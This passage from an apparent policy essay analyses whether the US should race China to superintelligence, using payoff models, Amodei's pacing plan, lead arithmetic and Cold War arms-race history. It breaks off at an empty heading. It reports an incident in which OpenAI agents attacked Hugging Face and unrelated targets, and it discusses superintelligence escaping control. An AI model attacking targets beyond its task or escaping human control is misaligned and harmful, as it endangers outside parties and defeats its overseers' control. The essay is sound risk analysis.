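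Researchers disagree about how likely an attack would be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and want to turn this into a system of deterrence. A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They add that a race would make war more likely in a crisis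 over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Deterrence is also dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there. They can't say whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war. Sarah Kreps, however, argues in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

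Katzke and Futerman base their second danger, loss of control, on the same military assumption. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if the AI stopped obeying. Such an AI would probably have to come from a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match gradual progress or interfere in time. A sudden jump leaves little time to find out whether methods for controlling weaker systems still work.

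People usually want America to win the race because it is a democracy, but Katzke and Futerman think that winning could end that democracy, even if the AI obeyed the people in charge of it. Those few people would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also force them to work quickly and in secret, with little oversight from elected officials.

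This argument is effective against someone who expects total and sudden victory. It is weaker against someone who wants to race for a large but ordinary advantage, because such an advantage would give rivals less reason to attack and would not require such a sudden jump. However, that person also has less reason to take catastrophic risks.

### How much the argument depends on cooperation

Katzke and Futerman illustrate a trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back while the rival races. (This reads the first number in each pair as the column player's payoff. If it were the row player's, as is usual, restraint would be best whatever the rival did.) A country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

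Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change three of its payoffs in turn. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing, because a race leaves less time for safety research and for politics to adapt. Next, they lower the payoff for racing alone, because rivals may steal the leading model or catch up before the leader gains a decisive advantage. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint, because countries that cooperate could share safety research and reduce the risk of war.

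| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Confidence in rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | above 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, at the start | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | none is enough |
| after counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | none is enough |
| after doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | none is enough |
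| after adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | above 33% |

They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes. But the ranking is enough to show that the dangers of a mutual race don't change the game, because a mutual race isn't one of the outcomes a country compares when it decides whether to exploit a restrained rival. After the third row of their argument, racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Only the gains from cooperation produce a trust dilemma. They may not have needed those gains, though, because a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI, and subtracting that risk from its payoff might have been enough to produce a trust dilemma.

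Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, argue without assigning payoffs that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way takes hold. They also recommend that a country research AI safety by itself and share the results, which requires no trust. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In RAND's terms, sharing such research lowers *c*. This makes any race less dangerous, but if *c* falls below *g* it also turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

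Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster has to be before states hold back. Two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% chance of disaster if the racer wins, and a pause for maximum safety, which carries none. They measure the harm of a disaster in units of the benefit of a safe win. If the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

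- Below about 1.6 units, both states race whatever they expect.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. If one state is clearly ahead, there is also a range in which the leader does best to pause rather than match the laggard's risk-taking, even if it cannot persuade the laggard to stop racing.

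### The reply

Leaders act on the payoffs they perceive, so a president who thinks that loss of control is science fiction and that supremacy is within reach will see a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even officials who take the danger seriously might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Katzke and Futerman imagine a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad and cares only about its survival, it will build superintelligence.

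Leaders may also value winning more than these writers assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AGI might cure diseases, counteract ageing and greatly speed up economic growth. A leader who expects all of that, and expects the winner to get most of it, might rate racing alone at 6 instead of the 3 that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign. That change would turn their final set of payoffs back into a prisoner's dilemma.

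Even a country that really is in a trust dilemma may be right to race. In the worked example, if China is equally likely to race or hold back, racing has an expected value of 2.5 and restraint has an expected value of 2. Racing always yields at least 2, while restraint could yield 0. Advocates of restraint therefore need to show that a government has good reason to think its rival will hold back, as well as that both sides would prefer to.

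Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race no matter what, and call such certainty unrealistic. But under their final payoffs, a country should race once it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race. Their better answer is that a country's own choice affects what its rival does, which a game with simultaneous moves leaves out. If American restraint raised the chance of Chinese restraint from 20% to 50%, holding back would be worth 2.5 and racing 1.4 under their final payoffs. Under the payoffs in the worked example, holding back would be worth 2 and racing 2.2, so racing would still be slightly better.

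The most practical objection is that nobody can check whether a rival is holding back. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and that checks can be useful even if they are far from perfect. A simple calculation supports the second point. Suppose Washington is 50% confident that Beijing is holding back, and needs to be two-thirds confident before it will do the same. If its monitoring would detect a secret project 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lifts its confidence to 71%. But if Washington starts at 20%, the monitoring has to catch more than 87% of secret projects. Countries that trust each other less therefore need better monitoring, but they are also likely to be less willing to let inspectors in.

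Better algorithms could also make the data centres smaller. Katzke and Futerman concede that smaller data centres, or training spread over many sites, would make a secret project harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want both monitoring and penalties, such as severe economic sanctions. Penalties lower the payoff for racing alone, so they could help even in a prisoner's dilemma, if someone can impose them on a superpower.

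### Disagreement about the danger

Most of these models assume that both countries see the risk the same way. If they disagree, the game can change completely. Let *W* be the value to a country of building a superintelligence that it can control, and *D* the harm of building one and losing control of it, both compared with a world in which nobody builds one. If the chance of losing control is *d*, racing alone is worth (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*, so restraint is better when *d* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%.

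Suppose both governments weigh the outcomes in this way, but Washington puts the danger at 15% and Beijing at 5%. Washington would hold back if Beijing did, but Beijing would race even if it were certain that Washington would hold back, because it estimates that racing alone is worth half of *W*. Washington can predict this. Since it expects the same 15% danger whoever wins, and would rather win, it races too. Washington is in a trust dilemma and Beijing is in a prisoner's dilemma, and the only stable outcome is a race. Swapping the two estimates gives the same result.

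A mistake about how worried the other side is can have the same effect. If both governments put the danger at 15%, but Washington believes that Beijing puts it at 5%, Washington will race. Beijing would have held back, but it joins in when it sees Washington racing. Washington's false belief fulfils itself, and Washington could hold it without thinking Beijing aggressive.

Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. leave for future work the case where governments hold different beliefs about the danger. Roussel et al. do argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a pause easier to sustain. Much of their evidence comes from American opinion polls, open letters and safety institutes in countries friendly to the United States. This evidence may show that one side is growing more worried, but if the other side's estimate of the danger stays at 5%, both still race.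 Restraint is stable only if each government believes that the danger outweighs the gain from racing and knows that the other believes it too.

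## How much caution a lead can pay for

A country that is ahead can exercise some restraint without trusting its rival. If the rival needs eight months to reach the capability the country has now, the country can spend several of those months on safety and still be in front, even if the rival takes no precautions. This gives a middle position between matching and restraint, which is that democracies should slow down, but by no more than their lead.

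Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an early version of the idea in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to beat China to superintelligence, partly for safety reasons. He thought a lead of only a couple of months would force the country to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, while a lead of a year or two would let it use part of that time to get its systems under control. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader can maintain more safety the further ahead it is.

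### Amodei's plan

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Two months later one of the signers, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down had become necessary, for two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

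He thinks that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them for such faults was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these faults, and researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

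1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
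3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

China limits how far the second step can go. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's essay, Bauschard (2026) highlights its statement that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei calls a Chinese lead a grave danger because those projects would take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and because even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

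To protect the lead, he wants tighter export controls on chips, more action against smuggling and better security for the most advanced models, according to a hostile account in The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026). He also says that any agreement with China would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei again rejected a pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Under the speed limit, which is the easiest principle to put a number on, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it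 to improve future models.

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

If the United States is eight months ahead and slows to half speed while China keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and lasts 16 months. In that time the United States makes the progress that would have taken it eight months at full speed, so it gains eight months for safety work.

If its rival keeps a steady pace, a country with an eight-month lead gains the same total extra time however sharply it slows. A complete stop would use up the lead in eight months and give the country eight extra months. Slowing to three-quarter speed would use it up in 32 months and also give eight extra months. In both cases, the extra time equals the original lead, and the two countries end up level. A government that wants to remain three months ahead can use only five months of the lead.

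The rival's pace matters a great deal, however. Let *L* be the lead, *s* the leader's speed and *k* the rival's, with full speed counted as 1. The lead lasts *L*/(*k* − *s*) months and buys *L*(1 − *s*)/(*k* − *s*) months of extra time. With an eight-month lead and the leader at half speed, this gives:

| What the rival does | How long the lead lasts | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace | 16 months | 8 months |
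| Steals half the lead at the start, then keeps its pace | 8 months | 4 months |
| Speeds up by a quarter | about 11 months | about 5 months |
| Slows down by a quarter | 32 months | 16 months |
| Also halves its pace | indefinitely | no fixed limit |

Copying can shorten a lead or make it last longer. Parrack warns that the American lead is nearly illusory if China can erase most of it overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it, and that American companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. But a rival that depends on copying also slows down when the leader does, because it has less to copy. If half of China's progress came from its own research and half from following American models, China would slow to three-quarters speed when America slowed to half. The lead would then last 16 months instead of eight.

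Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives some reason to think that copying matters this much. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by training on American models' answers and by using American chips, either smuggled or rented in data centres abroad. If so, slowing down would shrink the lead less than the simple calculation implies. But Anthropic competes with those laboratories, and outsiders can't easily establish how much of their progress depends on copying.

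A rival might also speed up because it sees a chance to win. The critic in The Patriot Post objects that Amodei's bet requires the United States to hold back before it can know whether China will do the same. That is true, but a country with an eight-month lead could decide in advance to hold back for two months, learn something about how China responds, and return to full speed with about six months of its lead left.

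Using the whole eight-month lead for caution is riskier than using part of it, because the rival catches up. Anthropic warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models with fewer safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate. A country that used all eight months would enter that situation with much more powerful AI than it has today. Unless it had used the extra time to solve the main safety problems or reach an agreement, it would only have delayed the race to the bottom.

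### How long the American lead is

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. It thought the lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on American models. In October, Parrack still put the lead at a few months.

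The year or two of extra time that Amodei wants is longer than the lead American companies have now, and about as long as the lead his company hopes they could have in 2028. His plan works only if export controls lengthen the lead or China slows down too.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes a similar objection for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the lead is nowhere near long enough to allow that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. This fallback is close to Amodei's main plan, so the two differ mostly over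 what to try first.

A lead of a few months would still leave time for some useful precautions. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is experimenting with, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that a precaution can last much longer than the delay it causes.

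Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in August that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. But a one-month delay would leave most of a several-month lead intact. His warning makes sense only if the lead is much shorter than Anthropic and Parrack think or each month of it is extremely valuable.

#### The lead in computing power

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap between models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. The United States and its allies also have chips from Google and Amazon, which are producing more of their own.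 Anthropic adds that China cannot mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips.

Parrack's ratio of American to Chinese computing power is nine to one, and he tries to estimate how much faster such a lead makes research. Each additional computer speeds up research less than the last, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart might therefore do research only about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally good. The company could match China's pace with a fraction of its computers and use others for safety and security.

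These numbers make the case for restraint much stronger. An American company working at half speed would still move at 95% of the Chinese pace, and an eight-month lead would last more than 13 years. But a country doing research 1.9 times as fast should also be pulling away quickly, and the lead in models is still only a few months. China may be keeping up by copying and by renting American chips. In that case, the American advantage in computing power is real, but the United States cannot rely on all of it until it stops both practices.

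Parrack names three ways the argument could fail. China might pool its computers in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might break down, or the United States might misjudge its position and lose the lead by accident. But he also argues that pacing might not slow development at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks.

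Someone also has to judge how long the lead is. AI companies know the most about their own unreleased models, but they have a stake in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower progress, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Embedded evaluators who report to a government could help by tracking each company's progress, but they would not help estimate China's.

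Another difficulty with building a lead for the sake of safety is that a company or country usually has to go fast to get one. Amodei says that the leading company has the most power to draw others towards good safety practices, and concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could set a good example from second place. This objection mostly does not apply to a lead that comes from chips and export controls, because the leader does not have to skip tests to get it.

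### What each month is worth

Amodei's rule sets a maximum, and a government that accepts it still has to decide how much of the lead to give up for caution. It can help to compare *qV*, the gain from making a rival's victory less likely, with *rC*, the added danger of catastrophe, because dropping a limit is worthwhile only if *qV* is greater. All the figures below are illustrative.

If a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe, a decision that adds four percentage points of catastrophe risk is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by more than eight points. A ten-point cut would justify the decision as long as China does nothing. But if China responds by dropping its own limit, the cut may shrink to three points, which would justify only 1.5 points of added catastrophe risk. The decision would still add four, and China's response may add more.

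A comfortable lead makes it harder to justify matching authoritarian states' risk-taking, because there is less to gain. If the United States is eight months ahead and a safety test takes two, skipping the test barely changes the chance that China overtakes it. With a one-month lead, the same test might put China ahead.

The same comparison works month by month. Suppose the first month spent on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by two points, and each further month lowers it by half as much as the one before. Suppose also that every month spent raises the chance of a Chinese victory by one point. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe should spend a month on safety if it lowers the risk by more than half a point. The first two months do, and the third breaks even, so this person should leave most of an eight-month lead unused. Someone who thinks a Chinese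 victory would be only a tenth as bad should spend five months on safety.

If every month of delay lowered the risk by a full point, the first person should keep slowing down even after the lead was gone. Stopping when the lead runs out is right only if the chance or the harm of defeat jumps when the rival catches up. Amodei's rule therefore depends on the belief that being slightly behind is far worse than being slightly ahead.

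### What a lead buys

Donald Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". This belief affects how much risk people accept. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which RAND asked participants how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

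Bauschard accepts that the United States must keep up with China, but asks what it would be ahead in. One country may have the best model while the other has better robots, more factories or more users. Turning a better model into a fleet of drones also takes minerals, parts and trained soldiers. He also points out that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but, in the passage about China, assumes it will remain a weapon controlled by the state that built it.

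Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposes any slowdown. Leavy calls pacing self-sabotage and argues that China is already ahead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. People downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would make American open-weight models impossible, because it requires an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. If that is right, the plan would reduce American influence abroad, which a lead measured in months doesn't capture. But Leavy's argument also unintentionally supports the point about different kinds of lead, because it implies that a country can be months ahead at the frontier and still lose a contest that matters.

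Anthropic gives an example of what a lead of a few months can be worth. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. The model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the weaknesses. This advantage is serious but temporary, and better defences can reduce it. Anthropic itself says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

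#### Fearon on nuclear weapons

In a chapter of the Perry World House volume on AGI, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that coming first would give a country dominance over a nuclear power. To prevent retaliation, the country with the better AI would need to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

Fearon thinks that AI, however intelligent, is unlikely to make possible either a disarming strike on an opponent's nuclear forces or a complete defense against nuclear attack. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right without a full rehearsal, and the opponent could use decoys to make the task harder. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that agents had already smuggled into a city.

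Economic growth would not bring dominance either. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

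If Fearon is right, *V* is smaller than advocates of matching suppose, because China could not use its lead to conquer the United States. An American lead would also be worth less. His argument is less reassuring for Taiwan. He accepts that AI could help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He also accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He takes no position on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, so his chapter does not change *C*.

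Even if Fearon is right, a preventive attack remains a danger because, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume, stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and give it a reason to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI. A government with a longer lead can be more cautious, but trying to extend that lead may make its rival more desperate.

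#### Kreps's case for speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, whose chapter is in the same volume, gives a reason to think that slowing down could be dangerous. She thinks the main risk comes before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend to do. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Halving the speed of AI development would double the length of this uncertain period, creating more chances for a fatal mistake.

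She also expects AGI to help once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals who shared some of these forecasts would be less likely to misread one another.

Her argument depends on development being open as well as fast. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use, and admits that a country may be at a disadvantage if it reveals more than its rival. In the Cold War, reconnaissance satellites and a direct line between the leaders gave each side better information without requiring either to build weapons faster. Embedded evaluators could similarly keep governments informed about each other's AI while development moved more slowly, if governments shared what the evaluators found.

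Kreps also thought in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who argues in the next chapter that unrestrained competition invites disaster, expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the uncertain period will be short, and the extra months a lead can provide would lengthen it only slightly. He also notes that leading companies had in some cases cut outside testing of new models from months to days or weeks. The faster route Kreps recommends would therefore need some other protection against corner-cutting.

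#### Preparing to come second

Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the harm of losing than try to win or slow down. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against whatever threats its rivals' AI makes possible. They take the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers' relations became more stable as each grew confident that it could survive a first strike and retaliate. The strategy does not restrict American progress, and is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

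Such preparations lower *V* in the break-even test. If a Chinese victory would be a quarter as bad as a catastrophe instead of half as bad, adding four percentage points of catastrophe risk would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of that victory by more than 16 points, instead of more than eight. Preparing to come second therefore makes restraint less dangerous, which agrees with Jervis's observation that a state that could survive being cheated can wait and see.

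*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) goes further and treats resilience as a way of winning. It describes the competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles failures well can come out ahead of one that builds the best model first. This is persuasive for accidents from which a country recovers, but much less so for loss of control of a superintelligence, from which there might be no recovery. A country that feared this would still want to use its lead to prevent the first failure.

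## Past arms races and unilateral restraint

A government deciding whether to keep a limit has to guess how its rival will respond. Past arms races give some idea, because historians now know much of what each side believed and what its rival was doing. The United States has raced against opponents who were making little progress. It has also given up a class of weapons that the Soviet Union went on developing in secret, and announced unilateral cuts that the Soviet Union answered within eight days.

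### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and other émigré physicists in America feared that Germany would use it to build an atomic bomb. That fear was the main motive for most of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project. But Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the workers and raw materials were needed for other weapons.

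The Americans didn't know that Germany had no bomb on the way, and by 1944 they were spending 0.4% of national output on their own. The Bulletin argues that the scientists were right to go ahead in 1942, given how little they could find out about the German work. That seems correct, because even a modest chance of a German bomb justified a great deal of effort when the Nazis might otherwise have had the only nuclear weapons in the world. Continuing is harder to defend on those grounds after late 1944, when it became clear that no German bomb was coming. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave because the reason for the work had gone, but very few of his colleagues did the same.

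The belief that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb helped to start a race with the Soviet Union, though Germany itself never sped up in response. Soviet spies inside the American project passed on its designs, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the American programme saved it years of work.

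### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American analysts concluded that it would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States, enough to threaten the bomber bases on which American deterrence depended. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and the September 1961 intelligence estimate, published in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), show how the numbers fell:

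| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

Even the last estimate of Soviet ICBMs was too high. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. It had four in 1961, according to the Bulletin, while the United States had about forty, a gap of about ten to one in its favour.

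The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production or deployment. According to the CIA history, they would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat seemed too important and defence planners needed figures. They reasoned that the Soviet Union must be quickly deploying a missile so valuable to its strategy, and that finding no missiles in the field did not mean there were none. In fact, Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a better one.

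People on both sides also had reasons to keep estimates of Soviet missiles high. The US Air Force, which would operate the American missiles, consistently gave higher estimates than the other services, and in September 1961 it still thought the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. He gained the prestige he wanted, but then faced a much larger American missile force. An authoritarian rival can therefore encourage the belief that leads a democracy to race against it.

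Better intelligence, including photographs from the first spy satellites, dispelled the supposed missile gap, but the build-up continued. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 of the larger Titan IIs. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, conceded in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

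The Soviet Union then built the missiles that America had feared. It had 105–120 ICBM launchers in operation by October 1963, according to a later estimate published by the US State Department, and around 1,500 by the early 1970s. This growth followed the American build-up, but the build-up may not have caused all of it. In September 1961, American analysts thought that Soviet leaders had always wanted several hundred launchers and were waiting for the second model of missile. If they were right, the Soviet Union would have built a few hundred missiles anyway. The American build-up may help to explain why it went on to 1,500, and why Khrushchev tried in 1962 to make up for his weakness by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba.

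### Biological weapons after 1969

Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities, and in April 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a convention that banned the weapons. Britain's draft had provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed this provision.

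The Soviet leadership had already decided to do the opposite, approving a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research and production facilities, and some of its factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. A large part of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, said in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999) that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees.

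The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical example against trusting an authoritarian rival to follow a democracy's lead. The United States publicly gave up its biological weapons, let journalists watch it destroy them and signed a treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union still ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

#### Whether Soviet officials believed the renunciation

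Many of the people who worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme did not know that the United States had ended its own. Soviet scientists told Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, that they all had to attend briefings at which the KGB said the United States was still developing such weapons. Some found the briefings crude. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known the American programme was over, but may not have told their subordinates or the civilians who made decisions.

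The United States made the renunciation harder to believe. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information about American weapons research to Soviet intelligence since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret biological programme was continuing. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it had stopped by the middle of that year.

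Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered, and Milton Leitenberg's own statements about it differ. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was making one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the book more cautiously, saying that the deception may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. Leitenberg later told Congress that interviews with former officials indicated the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The Soviet papers he had seen never mentioned it, but they date from 1986 onwards, so they can't show what leaders thought in 1971.

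The decision had many other causes. The Soviet Union began its biological weapons programme in 1928, when no other country had one. By 1970 its biologists had fallen far behind the West, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw that the armed forces would pay for the research needed to catch up. He supposedly complained that nobody would fund ten medicines, then said, "Offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Genetic engineering seemed likely to make new kinds of germs possible, and the generals expected the Americans to exploit it. They also worried about China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969.

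American restraint therefore neither caused the expansion nor prevented it. A more convincing renunciation might have taken away one of several arguments that Ovchinnikov and his allies had for expanding.

#### Whether the cheating harmed the United States

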